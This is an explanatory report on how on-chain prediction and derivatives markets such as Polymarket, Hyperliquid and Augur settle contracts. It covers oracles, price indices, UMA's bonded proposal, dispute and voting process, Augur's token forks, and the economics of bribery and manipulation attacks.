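# How On-Chain Derivative and Prediction Markets Settle Their Contracts: Oracles, Incentives and Stress

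## How a blockchain contract learns what happened

A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many independently run computers, called nodes. Several blockchains also run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out on conditions fixed in advance. Prediction markets such as Polymarket use these programs to let people trade contracts on elections, sports results, court decisions and wars. Derivatives exchanges such as Hyperliquid use them to let people take positions on the price of Bitcoin and other assets without owning the assets. In both kinds of market, traders put up collateral, and the program later divides it according to an outside fact or price. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that daily volume on prediction markets has at times passed $1 billion.

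A blockchain contract cannot look up outside facts itself. Nodes agree because each runs the same program on the same stored data and gets the same result. The Ethereum developer guide *Oracles* gives the example of a contract that fetches the current dollar price of ether from a website. The price changes often, so nodes running the same code would receive different numbers. If one node computes 3 and another 7, they no longer agree on who owns what, and the shared ledger breaks down.

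An oracle supplies the missing fact. Somebody outside the chain finds it and records it in the ledger through an ordinary transaction, so every node reads the same value. This restores agreement among the nodes about what the oracle reported, but they don't check whether the report is true. If the oracle reports the wrong election result, they will still execute the payout based on it.

Blockchains exist largely so that strangers can deal with each other without trusting an intermediary, but a contract that relies on an oracle has to trust one. This is the oracle problem. *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) points out that even a contract free of bugs may depend on an exchange rate whose reliability nobody can ensure. The Ethereum guide divides the problem into correctness (the data come from the right source and arrive unaltered), availability (the data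 arrive when the contract needs them) and incentives (suppliers gain from honesty and are held accountable for mistakes). *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that in 2022 alone, 41 oracle manipulation attacks on blockchain-based financial services caused more than $400 million in losses.

### One verdict or a stream of prices

The demands on an oracle depend on what the market trades. An event contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Usually, a deposit of $1 creates one Yes token and one No token, which traders can buy and sell separately. Together the two tokens always pay out $1, so the deposit covers the winner's payout from the start, and no holder can lose more than the purchase price. Hyperliquid's *HIP-4*, the specification for its event contracts, bases settlement on a single number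 between 0 and 1. Each Yes token converts into that fraction of a unit of the trading currency, and each No token converts into the remainder. The oracle has to supply that number only once. If the number arrives a day late, traders' money is tied up for an extra day, but nobody goes bankrupt.

A perpetual future is a leveraged contract with no expiry whose gains and losses follow an asset's price. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as collateral and takes a $10,000 position on Bitcoin rising. A 10% fall wipes out the collateral, and any further fall creates a debt that the exchange may never collect. The exchange therefore has to liquidate the position, or close it by force, while some collateral remains. To know when to do this, it needs a current price at every moment, called the mark price.

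Hyperliquid's validators, who run the computers that process the chain's transactions, publish a price for each asset every three seconds, according to Hyperliquid's *Oracle* page. Each validator takes a weighted median of prices on up to eight exchanges, with Binance weighted most heavily. The system then takes the median of the validators' prices, weighted by the tokens each has at stake. Outliers distort a median less than an average. For example, if five equally weighted exchanges report 100, 100, 101, 101 and 150, the average is 110.4 and the median is 101. This oracle price determines funding, the payments between the two sides of the market that keep the contract's price near the asset's.

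Hyperliquid's *Robust price indices* defines the mark price as the median of three inputs: the oracle price plus a 150-second moving average of its gap from Hyperliquid's own price; the median of the best bid, the best offer and the last trade on Hyperliquid; and a weighted median of perpetual-future prices on five other exchanges. The same page describes the oracle price as wholly independent of Hyperliquid's market data, which is true for Bitcoin but not for tokens that trade mainly on Hyperliquid. For those tokens, which most need an independent check, the oracle leaves out external prices until the outside markets are liquid enough.

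A false verdict on an event contract pays the wrong side once, while a false mark price that lasts a few seconds can liquidate positions that would have been sound a minute later, and those positions are not restored when the price recovers.

Some event contracts, like derivatives, depend on a price. Hyperliquid's first event contract settles daily at 06:00 UTC on the exchange's own Bitcoin mark price, and Polymarket runs short-term "up or down" contracts on crypto prices. These contracts need only one or two price readings, but each must be accurate at exactly the specified moment.

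### Resolution, settlement and redemption

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) distinguishes three events that traders treat as one when they say a market has "resolved". Resolution is the decision on which outcome applies under the contract's rules. Settlement makes the payout enforceable against the collateral. Redemption is the holder's exchange of winning tokens for the money. All three can happen within seconds of each other, and software may carry out some of them in a single transaction, but each can go wrong separately, as when a contract settles without error on a mistaken resolution.

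Even after an oracle has answered, a winning token cannot be redeemed for cash until the contract has recorded the payout, which matters to anyone who lends against the token. A companion paper, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (Nechepurenko, 2026), traces 108,638 Polymarket contracts through these steps. By July 12, 2026, the blockchain held a recorded payout for 99,283 of them. One side took everything in 98,871 cases, and the money was split evenly in 410. The median time from the recording of a payout to the first redemption was 182 seconds. That figure covers only the fastest holder in each contract, and the records do not show how much winning money was still unclaimed.

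### Four kinds of judge

Liu and colleagues divide resolution into outcome acquisition, which means obtaining a candidate answer, and outcome validation, which means determining whether that answer becomes final. For example, a person who reads a score on a news site and submits it has acquired a candidate answer. Validation involves checking whether the match was over and whether the rules count extra time.

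A data feed does both jobs by formula. Polymarket's up-or-down contracts take their prices from Chainlink, a network that supplies market data to blockchains, and compare an average price at the start of the period with one at the end. A tie counts as Up. The same observations always give the same result, and there is no dispute procedure. This method is fast and cheap, but it works only when the answer is a number that a feed carries, so it can't determine whether a diplomatic statement amounts to a ceasefire.

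At Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, the operator does both jobs, and its own staff review the evidence and decide. An operator can handle any question that a person can, but every contract takes staff time. Liu and colleagues credit this model with correcting mistakes and preventing manipulation, but they assume a trusted operator, an assumption blockchain markets are designed to avoid.

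For most of its contracts, Polymarket relies instead on UMA, a protocol in which a member of the public proposes an answer and posts a bond, which they lose if the answer fails. The answer stands if nobody challenges it, and holders of the UMA token vote if a dispute persists. Most contracts never reach a vote, so the system can cover thousands of unlike questions without a central staff. Its weakness is that the vote is final and has no independent check, so a party that controls the vote can make a false answer official.

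Since May 2026, Hyperliquid's validators have voted on which event contracts to list and how to settle them. The first contract was on US consumer-price inflation and had drawn $11,268 in trading when The Block reported on it in *Hyperliquid rolls out validator-governed prediction markets for real-world events* (2026). Somebody still has to read the inflation figure, so the validators, who also process the chain's transactions, now act as an internal oracle. This describes the change more accurately than one developer's announcement that the need for external oracles was gone.

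### When a false result does not pay

Where a vote decides, its security comes down to a comparison of costs and gains. Let G be the most that a false result can earn for the people behind it. Let W be the value of the stake in the vote, meaning the tokens that voters lock up as the basis of their voting power, and let a be the corruption threshold, the smallest share of the voting weight that can decide the outcome. Controlling the vote then takes stake worth aW. If the attackers lose all of that stake afterwards, their profit is at most G − aW. Manipulation does not pay when

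aW ≥ G, or equivalently W ≥ G/a.

Liu and colleagues use 0.65 as the threshold for UMA. If a false result could earn an attacker $10 million, the total stake in the vote must be at least $10 million ÷ 0.65, or about $15.4 million. If the total were only $8 million, an attacker could control the vote with $5.2 million. Attackers who collected the full $10 million would then profit by $4.8 million, even after losing everything they had staked. A higher threshold reduces the total stake required, but it also lets a smaller minority block any decision.

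The formula's terms are hard to measure. W is the stake that takes part, which may be far less than the stake that exists, because checking evidence takes time and some holders will not bother. G is hard to know from outside. Liu and colleagues estimate it by open interest, the total value of positions still waiting for a payout. Open interest is a generous upper limit on what an attacker could take from one contract, but it leaves out profits on related contracts elsewhere, and the gains add up when the same stake decides several disputes at once. In *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets*, Nechepurenko (2026) shows that where the cost of interference is fixed, leverage enlarges the set of attacks worth attempting, although position limits and the cost of making large trades can reverse the effect.

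The most important condition is that attackers lose their stake. Slashing, which takes part of a voter's stake as a penalty, can apply only to votes that the system recognises as wrong. Where the winning vote defines the right answer, a dishonest majority counts as correct and keeps its tokens. The remaining deterrent is that the token may fall in value once people see what happened. If that fall costs the attackers a tenth of their stake, the inequality becomes 0.1 × aW ≥ G, and the stake needed to protect the same $10 million rises from $15.4 million to about $154 million.

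Liu and colleagues compared 3,029 Polymarket contracts that traders had challenged before June 2026 with the UMA stake available at the time. In 24 cases, under 1% of the total, all of that stake was too small to meet the condition. The other contracts meet it only on the assumption that a successful attacker would forfeit the stake, and UMA has no rule that would make a winning majority do so. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a second reviewer with the power to slash stake, along with a formal version of the condition that covers many simultaneous votes.

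### What the price of a contract measures

Doubts about settlement enter the price long before anyone settles. Traders collect on the oracle's answer, so a contract's price tracks the chance that the oracle will return yes, and that can differ from the chance of the event. Take an event with a 2% chance of happening. Suppose the oracle has a 5% chance of returning a false yes if the event does not happen, and a 1% chance of returning a false no if it does. A Yes token then pays in two situations:

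- the event happens and the oracle gets it right: 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0198
- the event does not happen and the oracle gets it wrong: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0490

The sum is 0.0688, so the fair price is about 6.9 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the event more than three times as likely as it is, because some 70% of the price is the value of a possible mistake. The distortion is greatest for long shots. With the same error rates, an event that is 98% likely would trade at 97.1 cents, which is hardly misleading. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) observes that such a price can be an accurate forecast of the oracle's ruling but a biased estimate of whether the event will happen, and that a casual reader cannot separate the two.

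Delay also lowers a contract's price. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) models the price as the expected payout multiplied by a discount for the time until holders can redeem. Its example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months the No side traded at around 96 cents. A buyer stood to make roughly 4.2% by waiting out the year, which is better read as a return on tied-up money than as a 4% estimated chance that Christ would return.

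Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from contracts that stayed near certainty for days. Such contracts trade further below a dollar the longer they have to run, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this pattern. Their estimate also includes any remaining distrust of the oracle or the platform, so it does not measure only the cost of waiting. If waiting alone cost 4%, the 6.9-cent contract above would trade at about 6.6 cents. Interest on collateral shrinks the part of the gap caused by waiting. Kalshi pays this interest, and Polymarket pays it on selected long-dated positions.

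### Stress, error and manipulation

Most contracts settle in calm conditions and reveal little about the mechanism. Stress takes a few forms. Sudden price moves force an exchange to value and liquidate many positions on prices that may be stale or far apart. A large sum that depends on one verdict raises G without raising the stake behind the vote. Rules can turn out to be unclear when events unfold in ways their drafters did not foresee. Data can also come late, or appear to. Nechepurenko found that on Polymarket's newer systems the median wait between the opening of an oracle request and the first proposed answer ranged from two days to more than eight, but this does not measure slowness, because a request often opens before the event it concerns is over. These pressures can coincide. In June 2026 a Polymarket contract with $345 million on it depended on whether an interim agreement with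 Iran met a requirement of "permanent" peace, as Dina reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (2026).

When a payout looks wrong, the cause may be honest error, ambiguity or manipulation, and each needs a different remedy. Honest error is common and usually mundane. Of 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54% found that someone had proposed an answer too early. A challenge and a second look correct this kind of error. Ambiguity is harder to resolve because the rules and the evidence may not determine one correct answer. In that case, it makes no sense to slash voters for a wrong vote, and the security condition no longer holds either, because it depends on everyone being able to recognise a false result.

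Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to produce a false or distorted result for gain. It can target the reference price, the judges, or the source of the facts, such as the website or instrument that a contract's rules name. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) identifies traders who hold a very short-term contract on an asset's price and trade the asset near settlement to move the price on which the contract pays. Where judges decide the result, an attacker can outweigh or influence their votes. Nechepurenko's paper on manipulation distinguishes it from two similar kinds of conduct. An athlete who throws a match changes the event itself, so an oracle that reports the defeat is right. An insider who trades on early knowledge changes neither the event nor the oracle's answer.

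More stake behind a vote makes it more expensive to control the voters. It does not stop a contract from paying out on a distorted price, or honest voters from relying on a source that someone has altered.

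## Augur: voting by token holders, with a split as last resort

Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum that opened in July 2018, has a procedure meant to punish voters who lie even when they are the majority, which a plain token vote cannot do. When a dispute grows large enough, Augur's token, REP (short for Reputation), splits into one version for each possible outcome, and every holder has to choose one. The designers expect traders to abandon any version whose holders lied, which would leave the liars with worthless tokens. Splits are slow and disruptive, so Augur tries to settle its markets in other ways first.

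### Why strangers might tell the truth

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, explains the idea in *SchellingCoin* (2014) with a puzzle. Two prisoners in separate rooms receive the same list of eight numbers and go free only if they pick the same one. Most people pick 100000, because it stands out and each prisoner expects the other to notice. Such an answer is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Buterin argues that the truth is the strongest focal point for voters who cannot coordinate. Voters submit sealed answers to a question such as the price of ether and reveal them shortly afterwards. Answers in the middle half of the range earn a reward, so voters try to match one another, and their best guess at what others will submit is the real price.

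Buterin conceded that anyone with more than half the votes could dictate the answer. A bloc with 49% could probably do it too, by announcing a false value in advance and frightening others into voting for it. In theory even a holder of 1% could succeed by adding a tiny bribe, but Buterin dismissed this as absurd in practice because it is hard to get everyone to abandon the true answer at once.

Ten months later, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, published a more serious objection from Andrew Miller. Suppose voters earn $10 for siding with the majority, and the true answer is No. An outsider makes a binding promise to pay $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins. A single voter then faces these payoffs:

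| | Vote No (true) | Vote Yes, without the promise | Vote Yes, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

With the promise in place, voting Yes pays more however the others vote. If voters choose the option that pays more, Yes wins and the outsider owes nothing. Voters don't have to believe that the attack will work, because the outsider has promised to pay those who vote Yes if it fails.

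Buterin considered several repairs. A later round of voting could decide who deserved the rewards from an earlier one, but an attacker who actually paid the bribe in some distant round could undo all the rounds before it. Voters could also split their votes so that the truth wins narrowly and the minority collects the bribe, but each voter would then gain by switching to the bribed side. A proposal credited to Paul Sztorc works better. Voters put down large deposits, and the closer the vote, the more of that money is at risk. The attack still works in theory, but the promised bribe has to exceed the deposit, so the attacker must show they could pay a much larger sum. Buterin also allowed that these votes might survive in practice because some people are honest even when it loses them money. A later forum post, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, suggests that even the version without deposits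 may be somewhat resistant.

### From first report to fork

Augur requires larger deposits as a dispute continues. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2019), the white paper for the system's second version, describes the procedure. Anyone can create a market by naming a source for the answer and a person to report it, and posting two bonds. The creator loses one bond if REP holders find the question invalid, for instance because it is ambiguous, and the other, at least 0.35 REP, if the chosen reporter is late or wrong.

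The reporter has 24 hours after the event. If they miss the deadline, anyone may report instead, and the creator's forfeited bond becomes the stake behind that answer, so the volunteer risks no money of their own. Any REP holder can then dispute the answer by staking tokens on a different one, alone or in a group. The first dispute round lasts up to 24 hours and later rounds up to seven days. To replace the current answer, the disputers need a bond of

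B = 2A − 3S,

where A is the total stake on all outcomes so far and S is the stake already on the outcome they favour. Suppose the first report puts 0.35 REP on Yes:

- Switching the answer to No takes 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 REP.
- Switching it back to Yes takes 2 × 1.05 − 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 REP.
- Switching to No again takes 2 × 2.10 − 3 × 0.70 = 2.10 REP, and the bond doubles in every round after that.

The formula gives each newly successful answer exactly twice the stake of all its rivals combined. If the market ends with 200 REP on the winning answer and 100 on the others, the losers forfeit their 100. Augur destroys 20 and gives 80 to the winners, a 40% return on their 200. Anyone who corrects a false report can therefore calculate the reward in advance.

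There are 11 million REP in total, and what follows a successful dispute depends on the bond's share of them:

| Size of the filled bond | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Under 0.02% of all REP (2,200 tokens) | Another round begins at once |
| From 0.02% to 2.5% | The next round waits for a new weekly window |
| 2.5% or more (275,000 tokens) | The token forks |

The weekly wait gives honest holders time to raise money for the larger bonds. Even with the smallest possible first stake, a dispute reaches a fork within 20 rounds.

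A fork lasts up to 60 days and delays the resolution of every other unfinished market on Augur. A fork over a Yes/No market creates three new versions of REP, for Yes, No and Invalid. Holders move their tokens into one of them and cannot move back, and tokens already staked on an outcome can go only to the matching version. The market resolves to the outcome whose version receives the most REP. The fork ends early if more than half of all REP moves to a single version.

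Tokens not moved by the deadline stay locked in the old version permanently. The first design, by Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018) in *Augur*, let holders move their tokens at any time and gave a 5% bonus to those who moved within 60 days. They had rejected penalties for absent holders, partly because exchanges keep tokens for customers and would have to choose a version for them.

People who staked on the true outcome during the disputes receive their 40% in new tokens of the true version, even if another version attracts more REP. Traders don't have this protection, because unfinished markets can move only to the version with the most REP. If that version is false, traders who bet on the false outcome collect the collateral.

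### The case for an honest fork

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, points out that an attacker large enough to win a simple vote may pay nothing. Peterson and colleagues argue that a fork makes winning expensive. They reason that traders will not put money into a version of Augur whose judges have lied. Without traders, nobody will pay to create markets in that false version, so it will generate no fees. REP gets its value from fees, so REP in the false version will be worth nothing, and honest holders will never move there. To win the fork, attackers must therefore move at least as many tokens into the false version as honest holders move into the true one, and those tokens will then lose their entire value.

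If honest holders move half of all REP to the true version, the attack costs half of the token's market capitalisation (the price of one token times the number in existence). The most it could earn is all the money in Augur's unfinished markets, known as the open interest, plus any bets elsewhere that copy Augur's results. Peterson and colleagues allow for outside bets of up to half the open interest, so the possible gain is 1.5 times the open interest. To make the attack unprofitable, the market capitalisation must then exceed 1.5 ÷ 0.5, or three times the open interest. If more than half of all REP moves to the true version, no attack can succeed, because too few tokens remain.

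Augur aims to keep REP's market capitalisation at five times open interest, to leave room for sudden jumps in betting. It does this by adjusting the fee it charges when traders settle, which starts at 1%. Each week Augur multiplies the fee by the ratio of the target capitalisation to the actual one, keeping it between 0.01% and 33.3%. A higher fee should make REP more valuable and discourage new bets.

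The fork also weakens Miller's bribe. In the simple vote, token holders who join a successful lie still collect the usual reward, so the attacker only has to compensate them if the lie fails. In a fork, they end up with tokens that traders have abandoned, so the attacker would have to cover that loss even after winning.

All of this depends on traders agreeing which version is true. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports ran a contract on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did so on July 5, but the US Department of Defense had not given the confirmation the rules required, so TradeSports paid out as though the launch had not happened. Peterson and colleagues concede that a case like this on Augur could leave more than one version of REP with some value. If tokens in the attackers' version kept half their price, the required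 multiple would double from three to six. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* mentions an Augur market on US elections that might have divided holders between the letter and the spirit of the rules.

### Side bets, a cheap token and absent holders

Anyone can write a contract elsewhere that pays out on Augur's verdict without paying Augur's reporters. Peterson and colleagues call these parasitic markets. They increase what an attacker could win and take away fees that support the price of REP. Augur cannot count them, since some may not be on a blockchain. With $1 million in Augur's own markets and $10 million in parasitic ones, REP would need a market capitalisation of $22 million to be safe, but Augur would aim for only $5 million. Peterson and colleagues had seen no significant parasitic markets by November 2019, but they regard the problem as unsolved and possibly unsolvable,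 even for centralised oracles. Augur's fee rule may aggravate it, because the fee rises when REP is too cheap, which makes parasitic markets more attractive.

REP's market capitalisation fell from $377.3 million at launch (Fortune, 2018) to $9.72 million on June 5, 2026, when a token traded at about $0.88 (Williams, 2026, *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*). If the token must be worth three times the bets it protects, REP could have protected about $126 million of bets in 2018 and $3.2 million in 2026. Protecting a single $100 million contract would require a market capitalisation about 31 times the 2026 figure.

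Augur can pass its own test at these prices only because so little money is locked in it. In late 2026, CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* listed a capitalisation of $6.48 million against $1.02 million locked in the system, a ratio of more than six. But the price had ranged from $0.19 to $0.87 within 24 hours, on a reported trading volume of zero. At the bottom of that range, all the REP in existence was worth about $2 million, twice the money locked. The page also still carried a notice for holders of the old token to migrate, so the listed price may not reflect the value of any version that survived the fork.

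Participation is harder to judge than price. In 2018 Peterson and colleagues assumed that honest holders would move only 20% of all REP, which made the required multiple 7.5. In a bleaker example, the multiple rises to about 63 if honest holders move 5%, side bets are twice the size of Augur's own markets, and false tokens keep 5% of the true token's price. Without evidence from an actual fork, the 2019 paper raised the assumed share to half, which cut the required multiple to three. Its reasoning was that nobody would choose to lose everything by not moving their REP. That is plausible for holders who are paying attention, but it doesn't cover those who bought REP years earlier and forgot about it.

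### The first fork

Augur never attracted the trading its designers had planned for. Daily users fell from 265 in early July 2018 to 37 on August 8. A second version launched in July 2020, and the project later went dormant for years. A new organisation, the Lituus Foundation, announced a restart on March 31, 2025, according to its *Our Work On Augur*.

Later that year Micah Zoltu, a co-author of both white papers, set out to force a fork as a test. The Defiant, a crypto news site, reported that REP rose 50% in a week as the plan won support among holders. In an August 21 blog post, the foundation backed the idea of a test but said it would not take part.

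The fork came in 2026 and was called the "Moon Fork" because the market behind it concerned Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon. Augur's *Phase 1* describes the stage before the fork as eight weeks of disputes, in which holders staked REP against an attacker until one side ran out of money or the token forked. The Defiant's syndicated article, *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, was written while holders could still move their tokens, so it doesn't give the result.

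The article presents the fork as a test under real economic pressure. The fork did test the software and whether holders would take part, but it tested the security argument much less, because the markets held too little money to reward a serious attack. It also couldn't show much about whether traders would abandon a false version, because hardly anyone was trading on Augur beforehand.

The foundation's next design, Augur Lituus, would sell resolution to other prediction markets and financial services. Some operators of side bets might then pay for the answers, though others could still copy them for free. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports that the new system is also built around forks, so REP holders would still have to choose the version they believe is true.

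## Polymarket and UMA: proposal, challenge and vote

Polymarket resolves most of its markets through UMA, which, like Augur, settles its hardest disputes by a vote of token holders. UMA's token does not split when voters disagree, so the vote is final, and an outvoted minority cannot move to a version of the token that backs the honest answer. In return, even the few questions that reach a vote usually settle within days, while an Augur fork can take up to two months.

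### A question and its first answer

UMA's technical documentation uses the sample question "Did it rain in Central Park?" Suppose Polymarket lists it for a particular day. The on-chain record holds a title, a description, and a key that converts answers into payouts: 0 for No, 1 for Yes and, where the rules allow it, 0.5 for a cancelled event. The description names a source, such as a weather station's daily log, gives the date, and covers awkward cases such as a trace of drizzle. The description determines how the question resolves, so traders who read only the title can be surprised by the result.

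Polymarket's software then requests the answer from UMA. Until the changes of late 2026, it sent this request as soon as it created the question, often long before anyone could know the result.

When the day is over, a proposer submits an answer, say Yes, with a bond that is typically $750. Each request can take only one proposal. If nobody challenges it within two hours, Yes becomes final, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward, which is $2 according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*.

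A proposer risks $750 to earn $2. If every wrong answer is successfully challenged, the proposer needs to be 99.7% confident (750/752) just to break even. Those terms suit people who answer thousands of easy questions. They also reward speed, since the first proposal shuts out all others, and rushing leads to mistakes. A proposer who names the winner five minutes before a match ends loses the bond even if that team wins. Liu and colleagues, of Yale, Duke and Runlet Labs, found that such premature answers led to more than half of the challenges they studied.

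Some proposers also hold a position in the market whose outcome they are proposing. In a large market that position can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $750 bond does little to deter a false answer. The protection comes from the likelihood that somebody else will notice the false answer before the challenge window closes.

### Two rounds of challenge

Anyone can challenge a proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If the proposal is found wrong, the challenger recovers that bond and receives half of the proposer's, according to UMA's *FAQs*. With $750 bonds, a challenger can gain $375 or lose $750, and breaks even when two-thirds sure that the proposal is wrong. A proposer has to be much surer of being right to break even, so a doubtful answer should attract a challenge if anyone is watching. Traders who would lose money from a false answer have more than $375 at stake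 and are the most likely to be watching.

The first challenge opens a second request with the same rules, and the question then settles on that second request. UMA's voters still judge the first proposal, but their ruling decides only who gets the two bonds. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the software linking UMA to Polymarket's newest contracts, describes this as deliberate.

In the rain example, suppose someone proposes No at noon, before the day is over, and someone else challenges it. Another proposer can answer after midnight, and if nobody challenges that answer during its own window, traders collect their money without waiting for a ruling on the noon proposal. This keeps one careless proposer or mistaken challenger from delaying everyone's payout for days. However, the software doesn't require the voters' later ruling on the noon proposal to agree with the result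 already paid out.

A challenge to the second proposal sends the outcome to a vote. Polymarket allows 24 to 48 hours for debate, then about 48 hours for voting, and expects a disputed question to take four to six days in all.

### Secret votes, a quorum and a 65% threshold

Anyone who stakes UMA tokens can vote, and each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. Voting rounds start at midnight UTC and include disputes that are at least four hours old, so a challenge made at 9 p.m. UTC is too late for that night's round.

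During the first 24 hours, each voter commits to a choice by submitting a hash, a string of characters computed from the vote that conceals it but can later confirm it. During the next 24 hours, voters reveal their choices, and the software checks each one against its hash. Unrevealed votes do not count. Besides Yes and No, voters can choose "too early", which sends the question back for another proposal.

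UMA calls its vote the Data Verification Mechanism (DVM). According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, the vote produces a result only if at least 5 million UMA take part and at least 65% of all staked UMA back the same answer. Otherwise, the question moves to the next round. When the system launched in 2023, voters could drop a question by leaving it undecided through four such moves, a rule meant to clear out spam.

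The second test is harder to pass when stakers don't vote, because their tokens still count toward the total. Before the 2023 upgrade, 18 to 20 million UMA took part in a typical vote. If 20 million are staked, 13 million must agree. If holders of 5 million don't vote, about 87% of the remaining 15 million must agree. The quorum of 5 million would matter only if the total stake fell below about 7.7 million.

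Until May 2025, a simple majority could settle a dispute. UMA then raised the threshold so that a divided vote would fail and give people time to reconsider. The change also made blocking easier. With 20 million tokens staked, a group holding slightly more than 7 million can now prevent any answer from passing.

Once an answer passes, the software records the payout, and holders of the winning tokens can collect their money.

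### What voters earn and lose

UMA pays all stakers in newly created tokens, which currently yield about 17% a year, whether or not they vote correctly. Stakers who vote for the winning answer also share a smaller payment, funded by taking 0.1% of the stake of anyone who votes against it or does not vote.

Take a round with 20 million UMA staked, in which 16 million back the winner, 1 million back another answer and 3 million are absent. The 4 million on the wrong side or missing lose 4,000 UMA between them. For someone with 10,000 UMA staked, the outcomes are:

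| What the voter did | Change in stake |
|---|---|
| Backed the winning answer | +2.5 UMA |
| Backed a losing answer | −10 UMA |
| Did not vote | −10 UMA |

The same person earns about 1,700 UMA a year for staking, so it would take some 170 mistakes or absences to wipe that out. When UMA's designers set the penalty at launch, they expected a staker who never voted to roughly break even over the year. A single vote makes little difference to a staker's earnings, particularly for a small holder. Somebody with 1,000 UMA ends up 1.25 UMA better off by voting for the right side instead of the wrong one, whether the question takes two minutes to check or an afternoon of reading court documents. Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty proportional to stake may be too small to make checking a difficult case worthwhile.

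### When the majority matches the truth

The software has no record of the truth to compare votes with, so it penalises disagreement with the winning side. UMA's FAQs state the result openly: voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority". Suppose the 10,000-UMA voter above is sure that the answer is No but thinks there is a 70% chance that Yes will win. Using the same payments:

- voting Yes is worth 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.25 UMA on average
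- voting No is worth 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 10 = −6.25 UMA on average

The voter ends up 5 UMA better off by giving an answer they believe is false. Their confidence in the facts matters to the calculation only as a clue to how others will vote.

Voters who try to predict the majority will arrive at the truth if several conditions hold. The rules and the public evidence must point to one answer, and most of the stake must belong to voters who check the evidence independently. Those voters must not be coordinating on another answer, and none of them can have more to gain from a false result than from the token keeping its value. They must also expect the same of each other, because a voter who is alone in voting honestly loses tokens. Most questions about sports scores meet these conditions. A question about whether a statement amounts to an agreement may fail the first condition, and voters then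 have to guess which reading will be most popular.

UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies secret voting with the same focal-point argument as Buterin's SchellingCoin. Secrecy stops voters from copying the running tally, but they can still agree privately beforehand, and UMA's voters also discuss open disputes publicly on Discord, a chat service. The voting website shows these comments with an AI-written summary that merges repeated arguments but does not check facts. UMA's voter guide warns that some commenters may be trying to influence the vote for their own profit. Voters can hold positions in the contracts they judge, a conflict of interest that became prominent in the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

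The guide also suggests that voters look at the market price. It tells them not to follow the odds, but to do extra research before voting against strong ones. This is sensible when traders know more than voters about the event. In a close dispute, however, traders are betting on how UMA voters will decide, so the price is partly a forecast of the vote. When voters consult it, an early lead for one side can reinforce itself.

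A dishonest majority would collect the 0.1% penalty from the honest minority, so UMA relies on a fall in the token's price to deter one. It makes stakers wait seven days to withdraw so that they cannot sell before the price falls. UMA originally assumed that the token would fall to zero, but its developers concede in the same FAQ that this is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could probably still sell for something.

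The general FAQs also overstate the cost of an attack, which they put at 65% of all UMA tokens. The rule counts only staked tokens, so an attacker would need fewer whenever some holders do not stake.

### The record up to November 2025

Nechepurenko used blockchain records to reconstruct how this procedure worked in practice. The study covers activity through November 30, 2025, across five versions of the program that registered Polymarket's questions and sent them to UMA. Nechepurenko matched each question to its requests by exact identifiers and left records without an exact link unmatched.

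| What the blockchain recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| Questions | 185,550 |
| Proposals | 159,447 |
| Disputes | 1,604 |
| Disputes over a replacement request | 253 |
| Official clarifications | 1,549 |

Challengers disputed about 1% of proposals, and only 253 of those disputes concerned a replacement request, where the vote can decide the payout. When a first challenge reset a question, the median wait for a new proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version. After a challenge to a replacement request, the median time to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days. Most disputed questions therefore avoided a delay of several days because of the reset.

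A low dispute rate is encouraging but does not measure accuracy. An unchallenged proposal becomes the official answer, so the rate would not reflect a false one that nobody noticed. Nechepurenko also reports that in late 2025 over 99.7% of first proposals in one group matched the final result, but this figure has the same problem, because most of those proposals became the final result without a challenge.

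Clarifications are official notes that Polymarket adds to a question's rules after listing it. Polymarket's policy does not allow them to change the question's fundamental intent. The 1,549 notes affected 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total. Nechepurenko paired each note with every request that its question had generated, which gave 1,711 pairs. In 1,426 of them, or 83%, the note came after the request and before the first proposal. This timing is the least disruptive for UMA's voters, because the proposer could have read the same rules they use to judge the proposal. Some traders may have bought under the earlier wording, though. In 60 pairs the note followed a proposal on a replacement request, and in 51 it followed settlement. The timing alone does not show that any of these notes altered a result.

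The largest gap in the data is when each answer became knowable. The blockchain does not record when a referee blew the whistle or a ministry published its figures, and Nechepurenko found no reliable substitute for any of the 185,550 questions. The study therefore cannot measure how quickly proposers acted once the evidence existed. It also cannot establish whether unclear rules caused disputes, exactly when a vote produced its result, or who owns the addresses that made proposals. At the cut-off, 29,430 of the questions had not finished, though they may have settled later.

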